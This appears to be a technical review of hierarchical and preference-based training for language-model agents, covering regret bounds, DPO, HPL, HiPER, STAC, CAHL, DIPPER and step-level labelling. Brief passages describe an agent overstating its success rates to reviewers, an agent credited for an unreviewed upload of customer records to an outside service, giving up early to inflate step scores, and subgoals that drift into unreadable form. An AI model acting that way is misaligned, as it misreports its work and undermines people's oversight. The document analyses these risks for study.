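The bonus is sized to match the damage that a missed subgoal can do. A miss leaves the agent somewhere other than planned, so the rest of the run may be worth up to 200 points less. During learning, the planner also uses an optimistic estimate of what the rest of the run will earn, and a miss can add up to 200 points of error to that estimate. If the executor misses 1% of the time, these effects together amount to at most 0.01 × 400 = 4 points on average, and the executor's own reward falls by at least as much. The executor's reward for its own subgoal therefore accounts for the later harm, without anyone having to calculate what that harm will be.

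The bonus makes the parts composable, meaning a planner can chain them without looking inside. It can treat each subgoal as leading to one known state, as if every room in Dietterich's maze had a single door. Otherwise, the planner would have to keep re-estimating where each subgoal leads as the executor improves. In the export example, plain text scored 2 points higher locally, so any bonus above 2 points for preserving the types makes a reviewer's local choice the right one. Yan and Lipton's designer doesn't know how much is at stake later, so the bonus has to cover the worst case.

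Regret is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy available to it, added up over its practice runs. Yan and Lipton proved that total regret is at most the sum of the regrets within the subgoals, plus a term that grows with the square root of the number of attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Errors in different subgoals add up instead of multiplying because the bonus already accounts for the effect of one subgoal's failure on the rest. With a standard learning algorithm inside each subgoal, regret over K runs grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per run shrinks roughly as 1/√K. A hundred times as many runs make that average about ten times smaller.

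The book-summary experiment had no such protection. A summary that matched its passage could earn full marks while passing a false statement up to the next level, and errors compounded. Reachability is also harder to define for summaries because nobody can specify in advance the one state a good summary leaves the reader in.

The bonus can also cause trouble if reachability fails, for example when no way of exporting the records is certain to work. The 20 actions in the subgoal are worth at most 20 points in total, and raising the chance of success by 5 percentage points is also worth 0.05 × 400 = 20 points. The executor would then give up everything people value about how it works, such as careful handling of the data, for a slightly better chance of finishing.

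Numerical scores for actions are enough to teach the agent both to act and to plan. The learner adds up the scores within each subgoal to calculate the value of choosing it, so no person needs to judge a plan. This works because all the scores are on one scale, so 15 points earned copying records are worth the same as 15 points earned checking them.

### Why preferences may not rank subgoals

Preferences between actions may not be enough feedback, because comparing two ways of carrying out the same subgoal doesn't show whether the subgoal itself is good. Suppose the agent's copying step could copy every account, including closed ones, or only active accounts. The agent has two scripts for each option, and the first is slightly better than the second. Company A has to keep closed accounts for its auditors, while company B has promised to delete them. Reviewers at both companies would prefer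 the first script for either option, so these comparisons wouldn't teach the agent which accounts to copy for each company.

| Subgoal and script | Value to company A | Value to company B |
|---|---|---|
| X, first script | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| X, second script | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Y, first script | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Y, second script | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Reviewers at either company compare the two scripts for X and the two scripts for Y. The difference is always 0.1, so under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer the first script about 52.5% of the time in all four cases. A learner that receives these comparisons can't tell which company it is working for. If it chooses X and the company is B, it earns 0.3 instead of 0.9, a loss of 0.6 however many comparisons it has. Choosing at random would lose 0.3 on average at either company.

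Yan and Lipton proved the general version. For any deterministic method of learning the high-level policy from comparisons within subgoals, there is a task on which more comparisons don't reduce the method's loss. Their proof uses two tasks that differ only in which subgoal carries an extra reward. That reward is the same however the subgoal is carried out, so it cancels out of every comparison.

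Comparing across subgoals is high-level feedback, and here a small amount of it solves a problem that no amount of low-level feedback can. The first script for X and the first script for Y differ by 0.6, and about 65% of reviewers at company A who compare them prefer X. With 51 independent comparisons, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that preference methods identify differences in reward only for the kinds of comparison that people have made. Different rewards can therefore explain the same choices. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) first describes all the rewards that fit a set of comparisons, then examines which guarantees hold despite the ambiguity. A designer who can't remove the ambiguity can at least check whether the remaining candidate rewards lead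 to different choices of subgoal.

The problem remains under the regret model, in which people compare stretches of behaviour by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, instead of by the reward each collects. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that this model avoids a related ambiguity, in which adding a constant to the reward changes the best behaviour but not people's choices. But if two scripts for X start and end in the same state, they share whatever the company gains or loses by choosing X, so that amount still cancels out when people compare them.

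The limitation comes from comparing behavior within one subgoal at a time, since preferences between whole trajectories can be informative enough. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats preferences as weaker feedback than scores, because they reveal only the difference between two trajectories, yet it proves the same guarantee on the number of samples for both. The trajectories it compares can differ in their high-level choices.

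Coarse grades might be a compromise between scores and preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proves that, when an agent learns from grades of whole runs, its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs. The proof doesn't cover grades for separate subgoals. Company A's agent could still learn from such grades that X is better than Y, but only if reviewers apply the same standard to both. A reviewer who grades each script against other scripts for the same subgoal would give X and Y the same marks.

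### Judging the plan with a real or a perfect executor

When reviewers compare plans, they have to imagine someone carrying them out. Yan and Lipton consider two kinds of feedback that a designer could ask for. In current feedback, the reviewer judges how good the plan is given how well the executor now performs each subgoal. In idealised feedback, the reviewer assumes the executor would perform every subgoal perfectly.

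Current and idealised feedback can conflict. In the earlier example, where the executor often fails at the typed export, current feedback favours plain text until the executor becomes reliable enough, while idealised feedback favours the typed export from the start.

Current feedback is harder to give because the reviewer has to know how often the agent succeeds at each subgoal and keep that knowledge up to date. Idealised feedback doesn't change as the executor improves, so the reviewer can ignore the executor. Its disadvantage is that the learner applies each answer to what the executor actually does. If a reviewer prefers the typed plan because they imagine a clean file, but the executor produces a damaged one, the learner credits the damaged file.

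Yan and Lipton worked out how much this mismatch costs. Let N_l be the number of comparisons within subgoals and N_h the number of comparisons between plans. Their bounds on the agent's loss shrink at these rates, leaving out constants:

| Feedback on plans | Bound on the loss | Low-level comparisons needed to halve the low-level term |
|---|---|---|
| Current | N_l^(−1/2) + N_h^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
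| Idealised | N_l^(−1/4) + N_h^(−1/2) | 16 times as many |

The last column follows from the exponents, because 4^(−1/2) and 16^(−1/4) both equal 1/2. With 10,000 low-level comparisons, the low-level term is 0.01 for current feedback and 0.1 for idealised feedback. Reducing the term to 0.01 with idealised feedback would take 100 million comparisons.

More feedback on plans can't make up for an imperfect executor. Low-level training brings the executor closer to perfect, and the squared mismatch in each plan comparison shrinks in proportion to 1/N_l, where N_l is the amount of low-level training. But each additional plan comparison adds its own mismatch, so the error in the learned reward grows as N_h^(1/2) / N_l^(1/4), where N_h is the number of plan comparisons. The bound on the agent's loss divides this error by N_h^(1/2), leaving a term of N_l^(−1/4) that doesn't depend on N_h.

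These are upper bounds, so they compare what Yan and Lipton could guarantee. Idealised feedback may do better in practice. The mismatch should matter little if the executor is reliable at every subgoal in the plans. It matters more when people compare ambitious plans with modest ones, because ambitious plans usually lose more from imperfect execution.

A designer can make current feedback easier to give by collecting it after the executor is fixed. Yan and Lipton's algorithm first gathers all the comparisons within subgoals, then fixes the executor, then collects comparisons between plans. The reviewer therefore has to learn about only one executor, and a list of its success rates might be enough. Yan and Lipton leave open how an AI system could supply this information. If the system overstates the success rates, the reviewer's answers move towards idealised feedback without anyone noticing.

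The designer also has to know which question the reviewer answered. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) argues that what feedback reveals about a person's goals depends on what the person believes the AI is doing. Its main theory assumes that the designer can specify a model that covers those beliefs exactly. Reviewers who receive no instructions may imagine different executors, so their disagreement about plans can look like disagreement about goals.

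### When comparing actions is enough

Comparisons within subgoals can also teach the agent to choose between subgoals if the reward is linear, as Yan and Lipton assume, and the comparisons vary every feature on which the plans differ. A linear reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, with the same weights everywhere, so the learner can work out the weights from the comparisons and apply them to the plans.

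Suppose that the two versions of the copying step differ only in how long the database is offline, and that each hour offline lowers a script's value by 0.1. The scripts for X take 1 and 2 hours and are worth 0.9 and 0.8. The scripts for Y take 7 and 8 hours and are worth 0.3 and 0.2. These values are the same as company A's in the table above, but now the learner can compare the two scripts for X to find the effect of an hour offline. It can then measure that Y takes six hours longer and conclude that Y is worth 0.6 less. It could not do this with closed accounts, because every script for X keeps them and every script for Y drops them.

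Under this condition, the bound on the loss is N_l^(−1/2), with no term for plans. Yan and Lipton conclude that designers shouldn't collect high-level feedback if low-level feedback covers the choices. Someone still has to establish that coverage by listing everything that matters about the plans. If the list omits closed accounts, coverage will look complete and the learner will choose the wrong subgoal with high confidence.

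In the downtime example, the learner also assumed linearity, meaning that each extra hour does the same harm, when it observed the difference between one hour and two and extrapolated it to eight. For a migration that starts at midnight, the first seven hours might do almost no harm and the eighth might stop the office from opening. A weighted sum of hours can't represent this unless the designer adds a feature such as "offline during working hours".

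The goal function also limits the agent, which can perform only as well as the allowed subgoals let it. Yan and Lipton offer a partial remedy for numerical scores. An algorithm can try several goal functions supplied by a designer and gradually favour the one that scores highest, but it can't invent a better one. Finding good subgoals is a large part of the job for a tool-calling agent that writes its own plan.

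In the preference version, the large bonus also depends on people following instructions, because designers have to persuade reviewers to value reaching the subgoal above a chosen threshold. At a difference of 400 points, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that a reviewer essentially never prefers an attempt that missed the subgoal over one that reached it, so it does not account for the random answers that Christiano and colleagues allowed for. Yan and Lipton's paper is purely theoretical, so it offers no evidence of how closely real reviewers would match the model.

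### If someone can judge whole runs

The case for two levels depends on the assumption that nobody can judge a whole run. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) dropped that assumption in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* and compared feedback on every step with a single score for the whole run. Many researchers had expected the single score to be much harder to learn from, because it doesn't show which step deserves credit.

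They proved that the difference is smaller than it looks. Their method finds a reward for each step such that the step rewards in every recorded run add up to that run's score. For a run of H steps and n scored runs, the error in predicting how well a new policy would do is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C · log(|R|/δ) / n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward models, δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails, and C measures how well the recorded runs cover the new policy's behaviour.

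Jia and colleagues require coverage only of single steps, whereas earlier analyses required coverage of whole trajectories, and this can make C much smaller. Suppose a task has 10 steps that don't affect one another, and the recorded agent made the right choice at each step half the time. On average, only one run in 1,024 got every step right, so the earlier analyses would put C at 1,024. Each right choice appears in half the runs, so Jia and colleagues put C at 2. Their result extends to preferences between whole trajectories under the Bradley–Terry model. They conclude that any advantage of step-by-step feedback in practice probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms.

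To keep the same guarantee under this bound, the number of scores, n, has to grow with the cube of the run length, H, so runs that are ten times longer need up to a thousand times as many scores, all else equal. The recorded runs also have to include the relevant choices. If no recorded run dropped the closed accounts, scoring whole runs won't show what dropping them is worth.

The outcome also has to depend on the steps that people care about. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models trained to predict whether a piece of reasoning reached the right outcome. It shows that this training forces the model to track whether individual steps are correct only if their correctness largely determines the outcome and the model can't predict the outcome by a shortcut. Scores based only on matching records would therefore miss the upload to an outside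 service.

Jia and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Yan and Lipton's, because it starts with reliable scores for whole runs. An employee can read every call of the database job, and for a few important runs, doing so may be the better use of time. But when there are several hundred calls, the employee is more likely to score the agent's final message than the run. A learner would then fit its step rewards to a score the employee gave without considering most of the steps.

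## Training agents on preferences at several levels

The results from Yan and Lipton, and from Jia and colleagues, describe idealised learners. Other researchers have trained real language models on judgements of whole runs, stretches of a run and single decisions, and measured which combination produces the most capable agent. The judgements in these experiments almost never come from people, which limits what the results can show about human oversight.

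### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains an agent on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

DPO starts from a goal in which the model earns reward but pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before this training. That goal has an exact solution:

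π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here x is the situation, y is a response, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

A model's probabilities therefore imply a reward: the responses it makes more likely than the reference model does are the ones with high implied reward. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both responses to one situation, so it cancels. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

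loss = −log sigmoid( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ).

Suppose the reference model has a 20% chance of copying customer records in batches and logging failures, and a 40% chance of copying them all at once. A reviewer prefers the batches. Before training, both ratios of trained to reference probability are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training swaps the two probabilities and β is 0.3, the difference inside the sigmoid is 0.3 × (log 2 − log ½), or 0.42, and the loss falls to 0.51. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for its version of the loss, each update gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

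The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. If the model instead cut the probability of batch copying from 20% to 10% and that of all-at-once copying from 40% to 5%, the loss would again be 0.51, although the preferred behaviour had become half as likely. Developers therefore often add a second loss that directly raises the probability of the preferred response.

*EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) was an early use of DPO at two levels. One language model chose subgoals and another chose actions for a robot in ALFRED, a simulated household. The researchers trained a reward model on annotated demonstrations to give high scores to correct answers and low scores to randomly chosen wrong ones. They then used it to rank both models' answers on tasks without annotations, and made the DPO pairs from these rankings. The agent completed 62.4% of the test tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared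 with 50.4% for the best earlier system in their comparison. The extra training helped most when annotations were scarce. Success in unfamiliar validation rooms rose from 46.9% to 50.9% with annotations for a tenth of the data, and from 53.8% to 54.8% with annotations for all of it.

EPO relied heavily on subgoals and actions being separable. The reward model's input included the objects in the room but not how well the action model performed, so it could rank a subgoal first even if the action model could not carry it out.

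### Comparing runs, groups and steps

The DPO formula works for a response of any length. The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions, so its logarithm is a sum over those actions. DPO on whole runs therefore pushes up the probability of every action in the preferred run and pushes down the probability of every action in the rejected one, whether the action itself was good or bad. ETO, a method from 2024, trains agents this way on pairs of better and worse runs.

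IPR, also from 2024, tries to locate the credit more precisely. It replays an expert's run up to some step, lets the agent take over, and compares the agent's actions from there with the expert's. Researchers call this step-level preference learning, although each comparison covers everything from that step to the end of the run.

Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, argue that comparisons of whole runs are stable but don't show which part of a run mattered. Step-level methods estimate the value of each decision from a handful of trial runs, so the estimates are noisy. The benefit of a decision may also appear only several steps later. An agent fetching an apple from a fridge, for example, has to walk there, open the door and take the apple before there is any benefit. Their method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), adds comparisons of short groups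 of actions.

In HPL, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first attempts the training tasks as the expert. Software keeps only the runs that score well, and a smaller model learns to imitate them. This imitator then serves as the reference model and supplies the inferior behaviour to compare with the expert's.

The next step cuts each expert run into groups. Gao and colleagues tried four ways of doing this:

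- three groups of equal length
- groups of three actions each
- a cut wherever the imitator is unusually uncertain about its next action, on the theory that uncertainty rises between subtasks
- cuts chosen by GPT-4o, which reads the run and divides it by apparent purpose, such as finding an object or operating an appliance

For each group of expert actions, the imitator starts from the same history and takes the same number of actions. The expert's group is preferred and the imitator's is rejected. Because the imitator can pursue a different subgoal, these pairs can carry information about which subgoal to choose, unlike Yan and Lipton's comparisons within one subgoal. But the equal lengths can be unfair, because the method cuts off an alternative before it finishes if it needs one more action than the expert took.

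HPL also scores each group by having the imitator continue the task five times from where the group ended and averaging the final results. In Gao and colleagues' example, which uses three continuations, an agent has just washed an apple that belongs in the fridge. Two continuations succeed and one fails because the agent forgets to open the fridge, so washing the apple scores 0.67. HPL uses these scores to filter the pairs and sort them by difficulty, but not to choose the winner of each pair.

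Scoring a group by what follows it relaxes the main condition for separability, which is that the rest of the task must be worth the same after any acceptable way of completing a subgoal. If the imitator exported the customer records as plain text and the later import failed, the plain-text export would get a low score. The scores are rough because five pass-or-fail continuations allow only six possible values, and the standard error is about 22 percentage points for a group whose true success rate is 50%. They also measure what one particular executor can do from that point, so they are an automated form of current feedback.

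HPL minimises the sum of four losses: one for imitating the expert, and one DPO loss each for whole runs, step-level pairs and groups. The first three use all their data throughout training, while the group loss follows a schedule. HPL sorts the group pairs into a three-by-three grid by length and the gap between the two scores. Training begins with short groups that have a large gap, then adds short groups with a medium gap and medium-length groups with a large gap, and finally uses all nine cells.

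Gao and colleagues tested HPL on ALFWorld (household chores described in text), WebShop (a simulated shop with 1.18 million products) and InterCode-SQL (questions that the agent answers by querying a database). They trained the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open model. The figures below are averages of success rates and task scores across the three benchmarks.

| Training method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
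|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.01 | 60.93 |
| ETO (whole runs) | 55.43 | 63.47 |
| IPR (step-level pairs) | 55.49 | 63.82 |
| HPL, three equal groups | 58.45 | 65.20 |
| HPL, three actions per group | 56.74 | 66.29 |
| HPL, cuts at uncertain points | 56.95 | 66.93 |
| HPL, cuts chosen by GPT-4o | 59.44 | 67.28 |

The best version of HPL beat ETO by 3.81 points and IPR by 3.46 on the larger model. About three quarters of the lead over IPR came from ALFWorld, where success in unfamiliar rooms rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Success rates on WebShop and InterCode-SQL rose by less than 2 points each.

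Grouping actions mattered more than where the groups were divided. All four versions beat both single-level methods. On the 7B model, fixed groups of three actions gained 2.47 points over IPR, even though they can split a subtask, while GPT-4o's groups gained 3.46. GPT-4o's groups beat those from the uncertainty rule by only 0.35 points, less than the spread between repeated training runs. GPT-4o's groups did come first for both models, but the order of the other three versions changed with model size. Gao and colleagues also removed one loss at a time and found that performance fell most without the group loss. In a separate comparison, dropping the schedule lowered the 7B model's score by 2.5 points.

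The theory behind these gains is weaker than the experiments. Gao and colleagues prove that groups of a suitable length give less noisy training than either alternative while adding little bias. The suitable length grows quickly as the discount factor for later rewards approaches 1, the value they say suits their benchmarks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and β at 0.3, their formula gives a group length of more than 400 actions, but a run in ALFWorld has at most 30.

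### Separate credit for switching, planning and acting

HPL splits finished runs into parts, and the agent it trains doesn't have to name its subgoals. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the agent state its subgoals as it works. At every turn, a single model writes whether to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal, then an action. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, with the task reward as its only external signal.

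HiPER gives each of the three decisions its own advantage, which is an estimate of how much better the decision was than the agent's average choice in the same position. To calculate them, it learns two values. V_high(s) is the total reward to expect from state s if the agent picks a new subgoal now, and V_low(s, o) is the total to expect if it continues with subgoal o. Ignoring discounting, and in the simplest setting of the method, the three advantages are:

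- action: rewards until the subgoal ends + V_high(next subgoal's starting state) − V_low(s, o)
- new subgoal: rewards until the run ends − V_high(s)
- switch: (q − p) × [V_high(s) − V_low(s, previous subgoal)]

In the last line, q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it kept its subgoal, and p is the probability it gave to switching. Suppose a new subgoal is worth 0.8, continuing is worth 0.5 and p is 0.3. Switching gets an advantage of (1 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.21, and keeping gets (0 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.5) = −0.09.

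Because of the V_high term in the first line, the executor's training also depends on what happens after its subgoal ends. In the earlier example, the plain-text export scored 9 and left an import worth 2, while the typed export scored 7 and left an import worth 10. If the agent chooses each half the time, V_low is 14. The plain-text export's advantage is 9 + 2 − 14 = −3 and the typed export's is 7 + 10 − 14 = +3, so training favours the typed export even though its own score is lower. HiPER therefore doesn't need to assume that every way of finishing a subgoal is equally good for the rest of the task.

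The method still needs the end state to show the differences that matter. If the export tool returns only "done" in both cases, V_high converges to the same value for both files, their average of 6. The advantages become 9 + 6 − 14 = +1 for plain text and 7 + 6 − 14 = −1 for the typed export, so the method again favors plain text, the wrong choice.

With the 7B model, HiPER completed 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.3% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, the best earlier method in the comparison, completed 90.8% and 75.2%. It assigns credit to single steps without using subgoals. On ALFWorld, the gap was largest on tasks that require finding and placing two objects, where HiPER completed 95.5% and GiGPO 79.2%.

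Much of the improvement came from writing the subgoals down. Peng and colleagues gave the same output format to PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that HiPER builds on. For the 1.5B model, the format alone raised PPO's success on ALFWorld from 68.2% to 81.3%, and HiPER's separate advantages raised it further, to 95.3%. But the format lowered the untrained model's success from 8.3% to 2.9% and didn't help GRPO, another common algorithm.

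Written subgoals would be useful to a supervisor if they described what the agent was doing. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that HiPER doesn't ensure this. They used the released version to train a model with 0.6 billion parameters. By the end of training, the agent was replacing a subgoal only one turn old on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. The average ALFWorld subgoal lasted 1.7 turns, so it was closer to a comment on the next action than to a plan. The agent also sometimes kept a subgoal for too long. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues call the two problems together temporal abstraction instability.

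By the end of one training run, the agent wrote its decisions in a valid format only 1.6% of the time, yet it had reached 81.2% success on validation tasks. Task success evidently doesn't require readable subgoals, and a reward for success alone provides no incentive to keep them readable.

Their remedy, STAC, changes only the switching advantage. It subtracts 0.1 when the agent drops a subgoal after one turn or keeps one that has lasted at least eight turns. HiPER's estimate compares the rewards expected from switching and continuing, and does not depend on how long the subgoal has been active.

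| Best success rate, mean of three runs | HiPER | With STAC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8% | 17.6% |

On ALFWorld with the Qwen model, premature switches fell from 55% of turns to 7%, and the average subgoal lasted four turns. The penalty for switching early produced most of the gain in success. The success rate was 89.2% with that penalty alone, compared with 84.1% with only the penalty for keeping a subgoal too long, which was hardly better than HiPER.

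The size of these gains is uncertain because each method had only three training runs. The gain was also smaller, at 3.9 points, on the 1.5B model that Peng and colleagues had used. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues switched off HiPER's built-in penalties on its switching decisions for the comparison, and they acknowledge that tuning those penalties might have worked as well.

HiPER and STAC also relax the assumption that the end of a subgoal is known, since the agent learns when to move on. But the agent switches when a new subgoal looks more valuable, and nothing checks that the old one is complete. STAC's limits on turns per subgoal are rules of thumb. The upper limit, about nine turns, is the 50 turns allowed per task divided by 5.6, the average number of subgoals in solved ALFWorld runs. The same calculation gives six turns for tasks with two objects and 14 for tasks that involve examining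 an object under a light, so one limit can't suit both.

### Rewarding plans that the executor can carry out

A planner can also fail by asking for things its executor can't do. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the executor earns 1 for the action that completes its subtask and 0 for every other action, so it earns the same reward for a plain-text export as for a typed one. The planner learns from the task reward collected during each subtask. It also receives a short written summary of how the previous subtask went, which can at least show whether the file is plain text or typed.

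In *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Yang, Long and Chang (2026) make the planner's reward depend directly on the executor. In their example, a user asks an agent to add migraines to a medical profile and supplies a password. A planner trained separately from its executor writes "Update the user's medical profile with the new symptom", which is reasonable but omits the password. The executor needs a password to make the call, so it invents "password123", and the call fails. After joint training, the planner includes the password.

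Their method, CAHL, has the planner write the whole plan at once, naming the tool and arguments for each step. The executor carries it out and can adjust the arguments as results come in. Software then compares both with a reference solution:

planner's reward = number of correct argument values found in the plan + average match between the executor's steps and the reference steps.

A tool call matches the reference only if its name and every argument are identical. The executor has its own reward for using the required format, obeying the tool's rules and choosing the right tool and arguments. The planner produces two plans for each request, and training makes the better one more likely. The executor is trained the same way, using four attempts at each step.

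CAHL drops the assumptions that every subgoal is reachable and that the executor stays the same. The planner is rewarded for what its current executor achieves, so a sensible plan gets a low reward if the executor carries it out badly, and can get a higher one once the executor improves.

The formula's drawback is that it defines a good plan narrowly, comparing each step only with the reference step in the same position. If an agent sensibly added a step to count the old database's rows before exporting them, every later call would be one place out of line and lose its marks.

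With a 7B model, CAHL scored 61.1% on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of tool calls, against 60.3% for the best alternative. It scored 75.5% against 73.7% on API-Bank, which has longer tasks, and 75.2% against 73.6% on a set of questions that require web searches. On the Berkeley test, training only the planner gave 50.3% and training only the executor with the planner frozen gave 53.3%, both well below the 61.1% from training the two together.

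The planner contributed less. When Yang and colleagues ran the jointly trained executor without a planner, it still scored 59.2% on the Berkeley test and 73.4% on API-Bank. Adding the planner raised the score on the hardest API-Bank tasks from 55.0% to 62.6%, but lowered it on the middle level and on the Berkeley test's multi-turn conversations. The executor could often manage without the plans that a person overseeing this agent would review.

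DIPPER, the method from Singh and colleagues, treats the same problem as optimisation at two levels. The planner has to choose subgoals that maximise its reward, subject to the condition that the executor is already the best possible executor for those subgoals. A real executor isn't, so DIPPER turns the condition into a penalty. For a subgoal g in state s, define

gap(s, g) = V*_L(s, g) − V_L(s, g),

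where V_L is the reward the executor now earns for pursuing g and V*_L is what the best executor would earn. The gap measures the difference between current and idealised execution. DIPPER then trains the planner with DPO on pairs of subgoal sequences, where the margin inside the sigmoid is

β × Σ [log π(g⁺) − log π(g⁻)] + λ × Σ [gap(g⁺) − gap(g⁻)].

If the preferred sequence has the larger gap, the second term already widens the margin, so the loss pushes the planner less strongly towards that sequence. If the rejected sequence has the larger gap, the loss pushes the planner away from it more strongly. DIPPER thus relaxes the reachability requirement by training the planner to favor subgoals that the executor can handle now. If λ is too high, the planner keeps proposing trivial subgoals.

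The penalty discourages subgoals that the executor hasn't learned to reach yet. If no executor could ever reach a subgoal, V_L and V*_L are both zero, so the gap is zero and the formula doesn't penalize it. The method relies on the preference labels to rule out these impossible subgoals.

The labels are also meant to deal with non-stationarity, where a subgoal's value changes as the executor learns. Software compares recorded sequences and labels as preferred the one in which more subgoals ended close to the final goal. Singh and colleagues describe these labels as stationary because they depend only on the states reached, not on the executor's behaviour. But which states were reached depended on how well the executor performed at the time. A label recorded when typed exports failed 60% of the time doesn't change when the executor improves, so it may become wrong.

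The DIPPER experiments used simulated robots, not language models. DIPPER beat the other methods by up to 40% on pick-and-place, pushing and kitchen tasks, although three of those methods did better in a simpler maze. Removing the penalty made DIPPER perform worse.

### Where the judgements come from

All these methods need a way to decide which behaviour is better, but no person compares two subgoals, plans or actions in any of the seven papers.

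| Method | What judges subgoals or plans | What judges actions |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | A reward model trained on annotated demonstrations | The same kind of reward model |
| HPL | GPT-4o's successful runs count as better than the imitator's; task success sorts the pairs | The same, for step-level pairs |
| HiPER | Task reward | Task reward |
| STAC | Task reward, plus limits on how long subgoals last | Task reward |
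| STEP-HRL (Zhen and colleagues) | Task reward, on subtasks that the model DeepSeek marked out in expert runs | Whether the subtask was completed |
| CAHL | The executor's match with a reference solution | Match with a reference solution |
| DIPPER | Whether the robot got close to the final goal | Whether it reached the subgoal |

People are involved earlier and less directly. Crowd workers wrote WebShop's shopping instructions, and InterCode-SQL builds on a human-labelled dataset. DIPPER used one human demonstration for each of its three harder tasks. The researchers chose the tests of success and, for STAC, the limits on how long a subgoal should last.

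The word "preference" in these papers is accurate in its mathematical sense, because DPO doesn't depend on who picked the winner, but it's misleading if it suggests that people oversee the agent's subgoals or actions. People can affect what these agents learn only by changing the demonstrations, the reference solutions or the test of success. Someone who writes a good test does supervise the agent's goal, and that may be enough where success is easy to check, as with many database queries.

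For the customer records, a test that checks only the copied data would miss the upload to an outside conversion service. HiPER would give the upload credit for the successful import that followed. Assigning credit more precisely makes the agent better at whatever the test measures, but it can't account for anything the test leaves out. A reviewer who read the tool calls could reject the upload.

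Human review would be easiest to restore in HPL, where a reviewer could choose between the two groups in each pair. ALFWorld has 3,553 training scenarios, so with three groups in each and a minute per comparison, the reviewing would take about 178 hours. HPL now estimates how each group affects the rest of the task by running the task to the end five times. Reviewers would have to predict that effect themselves or see the results of those runs before choosing.

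## Rewarding each step on a person's judgement

When an agent exports customer records and then imports them into another system, a reviewer can score the export as soon as it finishes or wait to see whether the import works. The later score is better informed, but training on it also rewards anything else the agent did that made the import look successful, including actions the reviewer would have rejected.

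Outcome supervision trains a model on its results, while process supervision trains it on judgements of each step. For language models, process supervision began in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues proposed it for word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. PRM800K, a dataset from that period, contains labels for about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions.

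Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar for tool use on a smaller scale in *AgentProcessBench*, where people labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs by five models. A run's result often didn't reflect the quality of its steps. On one set of tool-calling tasks, 64% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and rewarding only results would penalise all of them. On a set of questions that require Wikipedia searches, 14% of the steps in successful runs were wrong, and the same reward would encourage them.

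### Why tool calls are harder to judge than algebra

A reviewer judging a tool call has to consider what the call changed as well as whether it was correct, because a call can send an email or delete a file. A wrong line in a proof does no damage, and the solver can go back and fix it.

There is also often more than one sensible next call. An agent that has never seen the old database may need to explore it first, and neither "right" nor "wrong" fits a reasonable query that finds nothing well. Fan and colleagues therefore used three labels: +1 for a correct step that makes progress, −1 for a wrong or harmful one, and 0 for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that returns an error.

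The right label for a step also depends on the steps before and after it. Under Fan and colleagues' rules, once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the copying script drops the no-email field, the query that lists the affected customers gets −1 even though the query is fine. Later steps matter too, because nobody can be sure that a plain-text export was a bad step until the import has run. The annotators could check both earlier and later steps because they had the finished run and an official solution. Two of them working separately gave the same label to 89.1% of steps.

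Rewarding an agent for its share of correct steps could teach it to give up early on hard tasks, even if the labels are accurate. The model with the fewest successful runs had a fairly high share of correct steps because it tended to give up early on such tasks, before its mistakes could multiply.

### Optimising one step at a time

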